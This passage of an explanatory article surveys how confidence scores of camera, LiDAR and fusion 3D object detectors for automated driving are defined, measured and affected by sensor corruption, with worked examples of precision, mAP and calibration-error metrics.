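# Calibration of Object-Detector Confidence Under Sensor Corruption

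## Detectors, confidence scores and degraded sensors

Object detection means finding the objects in sensor data and stating what and where each one is. A 2D detector draws rectangles on an image. The 3D detectors used in automated driving place boxes in the space around the vehicle. Each box has a class (such as car, pedestrian or traffic cone), a centre, a length, width and height, a heading, often a velocity, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A tracker then links boxes from one moment to the next, a planner brakes for or steers around the detected objects, and a fusion system may combine the boxes with those from another vehicle. A pedestrian scored 0.9 can lead to quite different driving from one scored 0.2, so it matters what the score means and whether it means the same thing in fog, in darkness or when a sensor is damaged.

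Much of the research on this question uses *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR. A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and measures distance from the reflected light. The one on these cars has 32 beams and spins 20 times a second, producing a cloud of up to 70,000 points per turn. Annotators drew 3D boxes around the objects in two frames per second. The two main sensors, cameras and LiDAR, complement each other. Cameras record colour and edges, but a detector has to infer depth from the images. LiDAR measures position to within about 2 cm, but only a few points land on a thin or distant object.

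### One frame through three detectors

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of PETR, a camera-based detector. The data for a single instant consist of six photographs and one LiDAR sweep, and PETR starts from the photographs. A neural network called the backbone turns each image into a grid of features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the edges, textures and shapes in each patch. PETR adds position codes that tie the patches to 3D space. It also holds 900 object queries, each a list of 256 numbers that serves as a slot for one possible object. Over six layers, every query gathers information from the image features and the other queries. Small output networks, called heads, then convert each query into a box and one number, called a logit, for each class.

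A logit can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), converts it to a confidence score between 0 and 1. For example, logits of −2, 0 and 2 give scores of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. Training raises the logits for queries that correspond to a labelled object and lowers them for the others. The sigmoid does not guarantee that a detection with a score of 0.88 has an 88% chance of being right.

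A LiDAR-based detector must first organise an unordered cloud of points. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which an encoder sorts the points into small cubes (voxels) or upright columns (pillars) and computes features for each. A backbone then extracts patterns at several scales, a "neck" merges them, and a head outputs boxes and class probabilities. Heads differ in how they generate candidates. Anchor-based heads adjust and score a fixed set of template boxes, centre-based heads pick out peaks in a map of likely object centres, and transformer heads use object queries, as PETR does. Beemelmanns and colleagues built their LiDAR model by attaching the voxel encoder of an older detector, SECOND, to the same query-based design as their camera model, which makes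 the two models easy to compare.

Fusion detectors use both sensors. BEVFusion, the usual baseline, runs a separate encoder for each sensor and projects both sets of features onto a common bird's-eye-view grid. It then stacks the two grids and passes them through another network. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) explains that this network can correct small local mismatches caused by inaccurate depth. A head on top of the merged grid then produces boxes and scores. Each score covers evidence from both sensors but doesn't indicate which sensor supplied it.

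A detector often predicts several boxes for one car. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting lower-scoring boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeating this with the next remaining box. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the volume two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. The fusion detector presented in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure twice, first to reduce its proposals to the best 100 (IoU limit 0.7) and then to remove duplicates from the final boxes (IoU limit 0.1). Query-based detectors can usually skip this step because their training assigns each labelled object to a single query.

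In the last stage, the system discards detections whose confidence falls below the detection threshold, which has no standard value. Beemelmanns and colleagues evaluated their detectors at twelve thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60 and averaged the results. They stopped at 0.60 because higher values would have left rare classes without detections.

### Matches, precision, recall and the summary scores

Evaluators need a rule for matching detections to labelled objects to decide which detections are correct. The older KITTI benchmark requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. nuScenes instead matches a detection to a labelled object of the same class if their centres, projected onto the ground, are closer together than a set distance, and it computes results at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule because even small position errors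 can greatly reduce overlap for small objects. A pedestrian's box is well under a metre wide, so a detection 80 cm off may not overlap it at all. The distance rule also separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) points out that LiDAR data are often too sparse to support such an estimate.

Suppose a frame contains four labelled cars, and a detector reports five.

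| Detection | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 m from car 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 m from car 2 |
| C | 0.6 | no car within 4 m |
| D | 0.4 | 1.5 m from car 3 |
| E | 0.3 | a second box on car 1 |

At a matching distance of 2 m, A, B and D are matches. C and E are false alarms, E because each labelled object can match only once. Precision, the share of detections that are matches, is 3/5 or 60%. Recall, the share of labelled objects that the detector found, is 3/4 or 75%. A detection threshold of 0.5 removes D and E, which raises precision to 67% and lowers recall to 50%. With a stricter matching distance of 0.5 m and no detection threshold, only A matches, and precision falls to 20% although the detector's output is the same.

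Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off over all thresholds. The simplest version goes through the detections from the highest score to the lowest, records the precision each time a new car is found, enters zero for each car that is never found, and takes the mean. At 2 m that gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.69. The AP is also 0.69 at 4 m, but 0.50 at 1 m and 0.25 at 0.5 m, so the mean over the four distances is 0.53. Averaging over classes as well gives mean average precision (mAP). (The official nuScenes calculation uses the area under the precision-recall curve and ignores regions where precision or recall is below 10%, so its figures differ somewhat.) Halving all five scores would leave the order of the detections unchanged, and the mAP would still be 0.53. Accuracy in this sense depends on how a detector ranks its detections, not on the scores themselves.

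The nuScenes detection score, NDS, adds the quality of the boxes:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum runs over five average errors, computed on matches at 2 m: position in metres, size, heading in radians, velocity in metres per second, and attributes such as sitting or standing. Half the score therefore comes from mAP and half from these errors. Caesar and colleagues report an mAP of 30.5% for PointPillars, an early LiDAR-based detector, and 30.4% for MonoDIS, an early camera-based one. PointPillars had a velocity error of 0.32 m/s, which adds 0.68 to the sum, while MonoDIS's error of 1.55 m/s adds nothing. MonoDIS also placed its boxes less precisely, and its NDS was 38.4%, compared with 45.3% for PointPillars.

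### Two meanings of calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the observed rate of correct detections. For example, detections scored around 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time. The standard way to show this is a reliability diagram, which groups a large number of detections into narrow score ranges, say 0.80 to 0.84, and plots each range's average score on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. If detections scored 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, their point lies below the diagonal and the detector is overconfident at that score. A point above the diagonal indicates underconfidence. In the example that Beemelmanns and colleagues plot for their LiDAR-based detector, the unadjusted scores are overconfident even on test data with no corruption.

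In robotics, "calibration" can also mean extrinsic calibration, which is determining the position and orientation of each sensor relative to the others and to the vehicle. Software needs these values to combine data from a camera and a LiDAR. Papers on robustness mostly use the word in this sense. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set of corrupted driving data, lists "miscalibration" among the hazards of driving, meaning that the sensors have shifted. "Sensor alignment" is a less confusing name. Poor sensor alignment is one of several faults that may disturb confidence scores, but a detector can be badly overconfident even when the sensors are perfectly aligned.

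### What corruption does to the data

Researchers tend to group corruptions by cause. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues, 2026) covers the related task of labelling every LiDAR point and groups eight corruptions as atmospheric, geometric or sensor-related. For confidence scores, it is more useful to group corruptions by their effect on the data, because different causes can damage the data in the same way.

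Some corruptions remove information. Darkness and glare remove contrast from the image, a dead camera leaves a gap in the view, and a faulty LiDAR may lose beams. A LiDAR that gets eight points from a distant pedestrian with 32 beams might get only one with four beams. With less information, a well-calibrated detector should give lower scores.

Snow and fog also add false points to the LiDAR point cloud, because flakes and droplets reflect laser pulses. Crosstalk, which is interference from another nearby LiDAR, has a similar effect. A cluster of false points can resemble an object closely enough for the detector to give it a high confidence score.

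Other faults displace the signal, so real measurements are assigned to the wrong place or time. If the LiDAR turns by 3° relative to the cameras, a car 40 m away shifts by about 2.1 m between the two sensors, which is more than the 2 m matching distance. If the LiDAR freezes for a frame, the detector combines a current image with an old point cloud. Motion compensation, which corrects each LiDAR sweep for the vehicle's own movement while the sensor spins, can also fail. Displaced data may be the hardest case for a confidence score, because the points still form a convincing car and only its position is wrong.

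MultiCorrupt includes all three kinds. Its ten corruptions each come in three severities.

| Corruption | Sensor | Main effect | Mildest to harshest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | camera | lost information | noise parameter 25 to 5 |
| Brightness | camera | lost information | added brightness 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Missing camera | camera | lost information | 20% to 60% chance of dropped frames |
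| Points reducing | LiDAR | lost information | 70% to 90% of points removed |
| Beams reducing | LiDAR | lost information | 16 to 4 of 32 beams left |
| Fog | both | lost information and false signal | visibility 300 m to 50 m |
| Snow | both | false signal and lost information | snowfall 5 to 70 mm/h |
| Motion blur | both | displaced signal | jitter 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Spatial misalignment | both | displaced signal | 1° to 3°, in 20% to 60% of the data |
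| Temporal misalignment | both | displaced signal | 20% to 60% chance of a frozen frame |

### The test sets and their results

Recordings of real bad weather are scarce and expensive, and they usually come from a different city and a different car, so a drop in accuracy could have several causes. Corruption test sets avoid this by using a computer to alter the sensor data in clean, labelled recordings while keeping the traffic and labels the same. In the largest effort of this kind, *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Dong, Kang and colleagues designed 27 corruptions at five severities and applied them to the validation data of three datasets to produce KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI-C has only 24 of the corruptions because KITTI lacks the vehicle positions, timestamps and all-round labels that the other three need.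 Simulation is limited because real conditions come in combinations, such as an unusual vehicle in heavy rain. However, Dong and colleagues compared their simulated weather with real recordings and found that detectors behaved consistently on both.

These test sets measure accuracy. KITTI-C results are in AP, and nuScenes-C and MultiCorrupt results are in mAP and NDS, along with the share of clean accuracy that a detector loses or keeps. Halving every confidence score would change none of these figures, and neither group of researchers measured calibration. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns and colleagues later added calibration measures to the nuScenes protocol and applied them to MultiCorrupt, where the calibration error of both their detectors rose.

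Accuracy results from 2023 and 2024 first showed where detectors were weak. On nuScenes-C, camera-only detectors lost the most accuracy. BEVFormer's mAP fell from 41.7 on clean data to an average of 22.8 under corruption, and to 5.7 in snow. The fusion detector BEVFusion fell only from 68.5 to 61.0 on average, but it dropped to 27.6 with motion-compensation errors and to 27.2 with a narrowed LiDAR field of view. A second sensor did not always help. In KITTI-C's snow, which corrupts both sensors, the best fusion model dropped from 85.9 to 34.8 AP, while the LiDAR-only PV-RCNN, which started slightly lower, still scored 52.4.

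In the MultiCorrupt tests, Beemelmanns and colleagues compared five fusion detectors, which kept between 80% and 87% of their clean NDS on average. The most robust, CMT, had been trained on data with one sensor randomly missing. Results on MultiCorrupt and nuScenes-C sometimes differ. Spatial misalignment barely lowered BEVFusion's mAP on nuScenes-C, from 68.5 to 68.4, but on MultiCorrupt BEVFusion kept only about 70% of its clean NDS. The metrics differ, but the larger reason is probably that two corruptions with the same name can differ widely in strength. A detector's robustness to "misalignment" or "fog" is therefore hard to interpret without the corruption settings.

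Work from 2026 shows clear progress against some corruptions and much less against others. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) trained a fusion detector only on clean data and tested it on corrupted data. It scored 69.5 mAP on clean data and 55.3 with four of the 32 LiDAR beams, compared with 47.3 for BEVFusion with four beams. With a single beam it scored 22.8. When both sensors were corrupted, it scored 63.9 in heavy fog, 58.4 in heavy snow and 52.8 under heavy motion blur. Ding and colleagues conclude that LiDAR corruption hurts every fusion model more than camera corruption does. Their figures support this for lost beams and a narrow field of view, but less well for weather and noise, where one older model, FUTR3D, kept 90% of its accuracy under LiDAR corruption and only 82% under camera corruption.

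Losing a sensor completely can still severely reduce a detector's accuracy. When Essl and colleagues removed the LiDAR data from BEVFusion, its mAP fell from 0.67 to 0.01. Without LiDAR, their modified version, trained on a mixture of data from both sensors, LiDAR alone and cameras alone, reached 0.20, and UniBEV, another recent design, reached 0.35. With LiDAR but no cameras, the modified version scored 0.64.

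Song and colleagues report the highest recent scores on nuScenes-C. Their detector scored 70.5 mAP on clean data, 69.0 in snow, 47.3 with a narrowed LiDAR view and 48.3 with faulty motion compensation. The last two scores are about 20 points above BEVFusion's 2023 results. The LiDAR-only version of the detector scored slightly higher with faulty motion compensation, at 50.2, so adding cameras did not help in that case. The detector may do less well in unforeseen conditions, because its image network was trained on the same 27 types of corruption before the test.

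## What it means for a detection score to be calibrated

A calibrated confidence score is the probability of a specified event. For a box labelled "pedestrian", the event might be that a pedestrian stands within 2 m of the box's centre, that the box fits the pedestrian closely, or that the object is a pedestrian rather than a cyclist. Each event gives a different definition of calibration, and the same scores can satisfy one definition while badly failing another.

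### From classifiers to detectors

The basic definition comes from image classification. A classifier looks at a picture, names one class and attaches a score. It is calibrated if

P(correct | score = p) = p

for every p between 0 and 1. *Beyond ECE* (2026) states the same condition for a finite dataset: among all predictions with confidence c, the correct ones make up exactly the fraction c.

Calibration is harder to define for detection than for image classification, where every picture has one true label and receives a score. A predicted box almost never matches the true box exactly, so whether it counts as correct depends on a matching rule. A missed object has no box and therefore no score, so it isn't counted when checking whether 70% of the detections scored 0.7 are correct.

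Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, dealt with missed objects by replacing accuracy with precision. In its simplest form, their match-based definition is P(match | score = p) = p. It covers only the boxes the detector reports, because they treat the detector as a black box. Without access to the candidates it rejected, they have no scores for the missed objects.

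### The matching rule

Suppose a car is 4.5 m long and a detector places a box of the correct size too far forward, by 0.3 m in one case and 1.9 m in another. The two boxes compare as follows under five measures of correctness.

| Measure of correctness | 0.3 m too far forward | 1.9 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|
| Match if centres are within 2 m | 1 | 1 |
| Match if centres are within 1 m | 1 | 0 |
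| Match if IoU is at least 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| IoU itself | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 1 − distance/2 m | 0.85 | 0.05 |

A 2 m rule treats the two boxes as equally correct. If a detector placed every car 1.9 m too far forward and gave every box a score of 1, it would be perfectly calibrated under this rule and completely overconfident under a 1 m rule. A sideways error of the same size would be worse in practice, because cars are about 1.9 m wide and the box would lie next to the car. The 2 m rule would still count it as a match.

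Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, put choices of this kind into one formula. A similarity measure L, such as IoU, compares the predicted box with the labelled one and gives a number from 0 to 1. A link function ψ converts the similarity into a degree of correctness, Z = ψ(L). A calibrated detector then satisfies

E[Z | score = p] = p,

which means that detections scored p have an average correctness of p. If ψ jumps from 0 to 1 at an IoU of 0.5, Z is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the formula reduces to the match-based definition. If ψ leaves L unchanged, the score has to equal the average IoU. A ramp lies between the two: ψ can, for example, stay at 0 up to an IoU of 0.5 and then rise steadily to 1.

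The choice of matching rule strongly affects measured calibration. Küppers and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used 2D detector, on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. For the same scores, the average gap between score and precision, called the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), was 19.2% when a match required an IoU of 0.6 and 32.5% when it required 0.75. A stricter rule can only lower precision, so it makes overconfident scores look worse and can make underconfident ones look better. A stricter rule can also reverse a comparison between detectors. On photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, Popordanoska and colleagues measured a calibration error of 8.0% for the detector RetinaNet and 15.8% for FCOS at an IoU of 0.5. At 0.75, RetinaNet had the larger error, 17.9% against 15.6%.

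Small objects make the choice harder. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studies infrared images taken from drones, in which the smallest people occupy about 4 by 12 pixels. A box of that size that is off by 2 pixels sideways and 1 pixel vertically has an IoU of 0.30, while the same shift leaves a 32-by-96-pixel box with an IoU of 0.87. When they trained a detector to match its scores to an IoU-based target, its calibration error was higher than without that training, rising from 0.069 to 0.076 in the images where people stood out least. They attribute this to the training lowering the scores of boxes that were visibly on target. They replaced IoU with the normalised Wasserstein distance, a similarity based mainly on how far the box has shifted, which is 0.87 for both box sizes under the same 2-by-1-pixel shift. However, this measure can be too lenient. A 4-pixel-wide box shifted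 sideways by 4 pixels no longer overlaps the person, yet its similarity is still 0.77. The 2 m rule in nuScenes has the same weakness for pedestrians.

### Match probability and localisation quality

Beemelmanns and colleagues apply two definitions to 3D detectors, one match-based and one location-aware. Under the location-aware definition, a score should equal the average localisation quality of the detections with that score. A matched box whose centre is d metres from the true centre has a quality of 1 − d/2, and a false alarm has a quality of 0.

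One score cannot in general satisfy both. The average quality of detections scored p is

P(match | score = p) × (1 − m/2),

where m is the mean distance, in metres, between the matched boxes and the true centres. If the scores are calibrated for matches, the first factor is p, and the average quality is p(1 − m/2). This equals p only if p is zero or every matched box is perfectly centred. For example, suppose that 80% of the detections scored 0.8 are matches, with a mean distance of 0.5 m. Their average quality is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Lowering the score to 0.6 would satisfy the location-aware definition but make the detector underconfident about matches. (The argument relies on false alarms having a quality of zero. If boxes that narrowly fail the matching rule earn partial credit, the two averages can coincide by chance.)

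The conflict appears in measurements. Wizwand's *Classification Calibration on nuScenes Singapore semantic shift from Boston (test)* (2026), a leaderboard page, lists results from Beemelmanns and colleagues for the camera-based detector PETR. Across six corrections to the scores, the average gap between score and precision ranged from 3.6% to 8.5%, and the average gap between score and localisation quality, known as LaECE, ranged from 21.8% to 25.7%. The same correction did best on both measures. Since its scores were within 3.6% of precision on average, most of its 21.8% LaECE must come from position errors in the matched boxes.

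Popordanoska and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained two detectors on street scenes with an added penalty for the gap between score and IoU. For FCOS, the IoU-based error fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.1%, but the match-based error rose from 13.2% to 17.5%. For RetinaNet, both errors fell, possibly because its scores were too high under both definitions and lowering them reduced both errors.

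The better definition depends on what other information the receiving system gets. A location-aware score suits a planner that receives only a box and a score, because it gives poorly placed boxes less weight. But such a score is ambiguous, since 0.5 can mean that a car is certainly there but about 1 m from its reported position, or that the box is perfectly placed half the time and a false alarm the other half. Braking is probably right in the first case and may be unnecessary in the second. A detector that predicts its position uncertainty separately can keep a match-based score and avoid this ambiguity.

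### Calibration by position and size

A detector can also meet the match-based definition with scores that don't distinguish matches from non-matches. Suppose it gives every detection the same score, equal to its overall precision. If three of its five detections are matches, all five get a score of 0.6. The detector is then perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the detections with that score are matches.

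The full definition that Küppers and colleagues propose is stricter:

P(match | score = p, class = y, box = r) = p.

The equation has to hold separately for every class, box position and box size. Suppose 100 detections of nearby cars have a precision of 90% and 100 detections of distant cars have a precision of 30%. A constant score of 0.6 matches the average precision, but it is 30 points too low for the nearby cars and 30 points too high for the distant ones. Distant cars have smaller boxes, so the score fails the stricter definition.

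Real detectors have milder versions of this fault. Küppers and colleagues found that the calibration error of R-FCN, another 2D detector, grew towards the edges of the photographs. In traffic, a pedestrian stepping into the road often first appears at the edge of the image. A small average error can also hide larger errors for boxes of particular sizes. In their results for a third detector, SSD, a correction based on the score alone brought the overall gap between score and precision down to 1.3%, but when they measured the gap separately for boxes of different widths and heights, it had only fallen from 11.4% to 10.7%. A correction that also used the width and height reduced it to 4.7%.

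Testing for the stricter definition requires far more data. Dividing the score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height into five ranges each produces 3,125 groups, many with too few detections to estimate precision reliably. Rain, occlusion and the number of LiDAR points on an object can also change the precision at a given score, so a detector with calibrated scores for every box size could still be overconfident in rain.

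### The scores for the other classes

The match-based definition requires the right class, so it counts a cyclist labeled as a pedestrian as a false alarm, just as it would a lamp post labeled as a pedestrian. For a planner, the two errors differ considerably, because the cyclist is a person and may be moving much faster than a pedestrian.

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that can express this difference. It covers the full list of class probabilities for a box, including one for "background" (no object), and requires each to equal the observed frequency of its class. If a detector gives many boxes 0.70 for pedestrian, 0.25 for cyclist and 0.05 for background, a quarter of those boxes should contain cyclists. The match-based definition also allows for 30% errors in this case, but it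 does not restrict what the errors are.

Huseljic and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN and DETR, the 2D model behind query-based detectors such as PETR, on photographs of giraffes and elephants. The highest class probability for each box was fairly close to how often that class was correct. But when they checked each class separately, both detectors (with Faster R-CNN in its usual configuration) were overconfident about the two animals and underconfident about the background. Averaging over the classes had hidden these opposite errors.

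Schröder, Schlüter and Lienkamp (2025), in *Calibrating the Full Predictive Class Distribution of 3D Object Detectors*, make the same case for automated driving. Their metric covers both the dominant (highest) class score and the secondary scores. They also propose two training loss terms, one penalising miscalibration of the dominant score and the other penalising miscalibration across all class scores. They compared training methods and post-training corrections on three LiDAR-based detectors (CenterPoint, PillarNet and DSVT-Pillar). For CenterPoint and PillarNet, combining the loss term for all class scores with isotonic regression, a correction that replaces scores with observed success rates without reversing their order, gave the best results for both dominant and secondary scores. The same method could not calibrate both together for DSVT-Pillar. Engineers using such a detector may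 have to decide whether to prioritise calibrating the dominant score or the secondary ones.

Many detectors, including PETR, compute each class score with a separate sigmoid, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. Huseljic and colleagues exclude such detectors, while Popordanoska and colleagues treat one with ten classes as ten separate yes-or-no detectors. The cyclist score of 0.25 then counts as a separate cyclist detection, which evaluators can check against other cyclist detections unless the system has discarded it for falling below the detection threshold.

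### Background and missed objects

A detector that reports only the easiest object in each scene can be well calibrated under all the match-based definitions, even the one that takes position and size into account. For example, a detector might report only the nearest of ten cars in every scene, give it a score of 0.99, and be right 99% of the time. Its scores would be accurate even though it misses the other nine cars.

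Huseljic and colleagues address this by adding each missed object to the evaluation as a prediction with a background probability of 1. In the example, this adds nine missed cars per scene, each with a background score that is wrong by 100 percentage points.

Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, distinguish "local" calibration, which concerns only reported boxes, from "global" calibration. Global calibration requires that, for every possible position and class, the highest score among the boxes that overlap that position closely enough equals the probability that an object is there. If there is no such box, the score counts as zero. One of their three measures adds up squared errors, with lower totals being better:

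Σ (1 − p)² over matches + Σ p² over false alarms + number of missed objects.

The detector that reports one car has a total of about 9 per scene. A detector that reports ten boxes per scene, all scored 0.8, of which eight are matches, has a total of 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 + 2 = 3.6. Both are calibrated under the match-based definition, but the second does much better on the global measure. When Conde and colleagues added missed objects to the results of a YOLOv5 detector, all three of their measures got worse, while D-ECE stayed the same.

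The sum of squared errors measures more than calibration, though. Detections scored at 0.5 are calibrated if half of them are correct, but each still adds 0.25 to the sum. The sum also depends on how many objects the detector finds, so an improvement may come from better detection rather than better scores. Raising the detection threshold can also increase the sum, because correct detections with low scores then become missed objects.

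A definition of calibration must also specify how to count duplicate boxes. Huseljic and colleagues evaluated Faster R-CNN with and without post-processing, which removes low-scored and duplicate boxes. On the animal photographs, the calibration error across all classes was higher with post-processing (0.140) than without it (0.077), but the error for the top class alone was lower (0.061 versus 0.080). These results are not entirely comparable because the matching rules differed. Without post-processing, several boxes could match the same animal, because the network normally produces several. With post-processing, only one box per animal could match, and any remaining duplicates counted as false alarms.

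In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) present a 2D detector that estimates the probability that a region of an image, such as the road ahead, is empty. A planner can't get this probability from counting missed objects after the fact. The detector predicts an intensity at every point, and the sum over a region, Λ, is the expected number of object centres there. If the centres follow a Poisson process, the simplest statistical model for randomly scattered points, the probability that the region contains no centre is e^(−Λ), or about 95% for Λ = 0.05. If these probabilities are calibrated, 95% of the regions with a 95% probability of being empty are empty. A lorry can extend into a region even if its centre lies outside, so a second version of the probability takes box sizes into account. Riedlinger and colleagues report that their model is well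 calibrated on image regions and detects objects about as well as standard designs.

### Ranking and unfamiliar input

Calibration is separate from ranking, the ability to give correct detections higher scores than incorrect ones. Halving a calibrated detector's scores ruins the calibration without changing the ranking. If every detection instead gets a score equal to the overall precision, the scores are calibrated but can't separate correct detections from incorrect ones. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven networks that reconstruct 3D geometry and attach a confidence value to each pixel. The confidence values ranked the errors well, but the error sizes they implied were off by a median factor of 2.4, and by more at high confidence. Such values could be used to discard the least reliable tenth of the pixels, but not to decide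 how much weight to give a measurement relative to one from another sensor.

Recognising unfamiliar input is another separate ability. Beemelmanns and colleagues use feature density to measure familiarity. They collected the object queries, each a list of 256 numbers, that had led to matches in the training data, and modelled their distribution. A new query has a high density if it resembles them. As the researchers made the camera images brighter, the densities drifted away from those of normal images. A low density means that a detection is unusual, not that it is wrong. The detector can correctly detect an oddly shaped lorry with a low density, and it can raise a false alarm with a high density when a cluster of false LiDAR points closely resembles a pedestrian.

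Confidence scores alone may give no sign of an unfamiliar object. Huseljic and colleagues ran DETR and Faster R-CNN on images containing none of the 80 object classes the detectors were trained on, and the detectors predicted background with high probability. As an example, the researchers describe an automated car whose detector could not distinguish a flock of sheep crossing the road from an empty road. Even under the definitions that count missed objects, the sheep would add no error if they were not among the labelled classes.

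## How calibration error is computed and what changes the number

Calibration is defined for every possible score, but a test set rarely contains many detections with exactly the same score. Evaluators therefore group detections into the narrow score ranges of a reliability diagram, called bins, and combine the gaps between average score and precision in each bin into one number. That number depends on the detector, which detections the evaluators include, how they group them and how complete the labels are.

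### D-ECE, LaECE and LaACE in 3D

Beemelmanns and colleagues divide the scores from 0 to 1 into 25 bins of equal width. Let n_b be the number of detections in bin b, s_b their average score and π_b their precision under the 2 m matching rule. With n detections in total, the detection expected calibration error is

D-ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |s_b − π_b|.

The sum weights each bin's gap in proportion to the number of detections in that bin. The absolute value prevents overconfidence in one bin from offsetting underconfidence in another.

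The location-aware version, LaECE, replaces precision with localisation quality, which is q = 1 − min(d, 2)/2 for a match d metres from the true centre and 0 for a false alarm. If q_b is the average quality of all detections in bin b, then

LaECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |s_b − q_b|.

*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) introduced LaECE for 2D detectors, with IoU as the measure of quality. If a match requires an IoU of 0.5, a box's quality in that version drops from 0.5 to 0 as soon as its IoU falls below 0.5. The 3D version has no such jump, because the quality reaches zero exactly at 2 m. However, the 3D version does not account for a box's size or heading, so a lorry's box with the right centre has a quality of 1 even if it is turned by 90°. Beemelmanns and colleagues assess size and heading with a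 separate measure, MCA.

The third measure, LaACE (location-aware adaptive calibration error), does without bins and compares every score with the quality of its own box:

LaACE = (1/n) × Σ |s_j − q_j|.

LaACE sums over the detections. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for 2D detectors and proved that it is never lower than LaECE. Positive and negative differences within a bin can cancel in LaECE before it takes the absolute value, whereas LaACE adds up the absolute value of each difference.

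Beemelmanns and colleagues compute each measure separately for the ten nuScenes classes, average over the classes, and then average over their twelve detection thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60. On clean data, the unadjusted scores of their two detectors gave these results:

| Detector | D-ECE | LaECE | LaACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETR (cameras) | 8.6% | 27.2% | 32.0% |
| LiDAR-based detector | 15.5% | 17.4% | 27.1% |

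PETR is the better calibrated of the two detectors by D-ECE but the worse by LaECE, probably because a camera-based detector has to infer depth, so its matches lie further from the true centres.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector reports 100 cars and uses only two scores.

| Score | Detections | Matches | Precision | Mean centre error of matches | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
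| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.5 m | 0.525 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 1 m | 0.15 |

The average quality in the first row is 42 × 0.75 / 60 = 0.525, because an error of 0.5 m gives a quality of 0.75 and the 18 false alarms count as zero. The errors are then:

D-ECE = 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.4 × |0.3 − 0.3| = 0.12

LaECE = 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.525| + 0.4 × |0.3 − 0.15| = 0.285

LaACE needs the error of each box. If every match is off by exactly the mean distance in its row, LaACE is 0.333.

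Now the detector also reports 300 cars with a score of 0.02, of which 6 match. Their precision is also 0.02, so they add no gap. But they bring the total to 400 detections, which lowers the share scored 0.9 from 60% to 15%. D-ECE drops to 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, even though the detections scored 0.9 are still right only 70% of the time.

Real detectors can output many more detections than there are objects. Oksuz and colleagues report that ATSS, a 2D detector, outputs an average of 86.4 detections per image on the COCO photographs, which contain an average of 7.3 labelled objects. To isolate the effect of extra detections on localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE), they padded the output to 100, 300 or 500 detections per image with dummies, which are one-pixel boxes with a score of 0. A dummy is always wrong, so its score of 0 is perfectly calibrated. LaECE fell as they added more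 dummies, while average precision stayed the same.

### The detection threshold

A detection threshold removes most of this padding. In the worked example, all of Beemelmanns and colleagues' thresholds exclude the detections scored 0.02. The six thresholds up to 0.30 keep both of the original groups and give a D-ECE of 0.12, while the six from 0.35 upwards keep only the detections scored 0.9 and give 0.20. The mean D-ECE is therefore 0.16 with or without the 300 doubtful cars. Averaging across thresholds gives confident detections more influence, because a detection scored 0.9 counts at all twelve thresholds and one scored 0.07 counts at only one.

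Many studies of 2D detectors use a single threshold of 0.3 instead. Kuzucu and colleagues show that the choice of threshold can change which detector looks best. Among five detectors tested on COCO, RS R-CNN had the highest D-ECE at 0.3 and the lowest at 0.7. In another comparison, Cal-DETR, which is trained with a method designed to improve calibration, had the lowest error at 0.3, but at every other threshold they tried, a simple correction to an ordinary detector's scores gave a lower error.

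The same threshold can also select very different output from different detectors. Oksuz and colleagues found that ATSS best balanced false alarms, missed objects and poorly placed boxes at a threshold of about 0.3, and Faster R-CNN at about 0.7. At those thresholds, each detector reported about six objects per image. Setting both thresholds to 0.3 would mean comparing the useful output of ATSS with a much longer list from Faster R-CNN.

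### Bins and sample size

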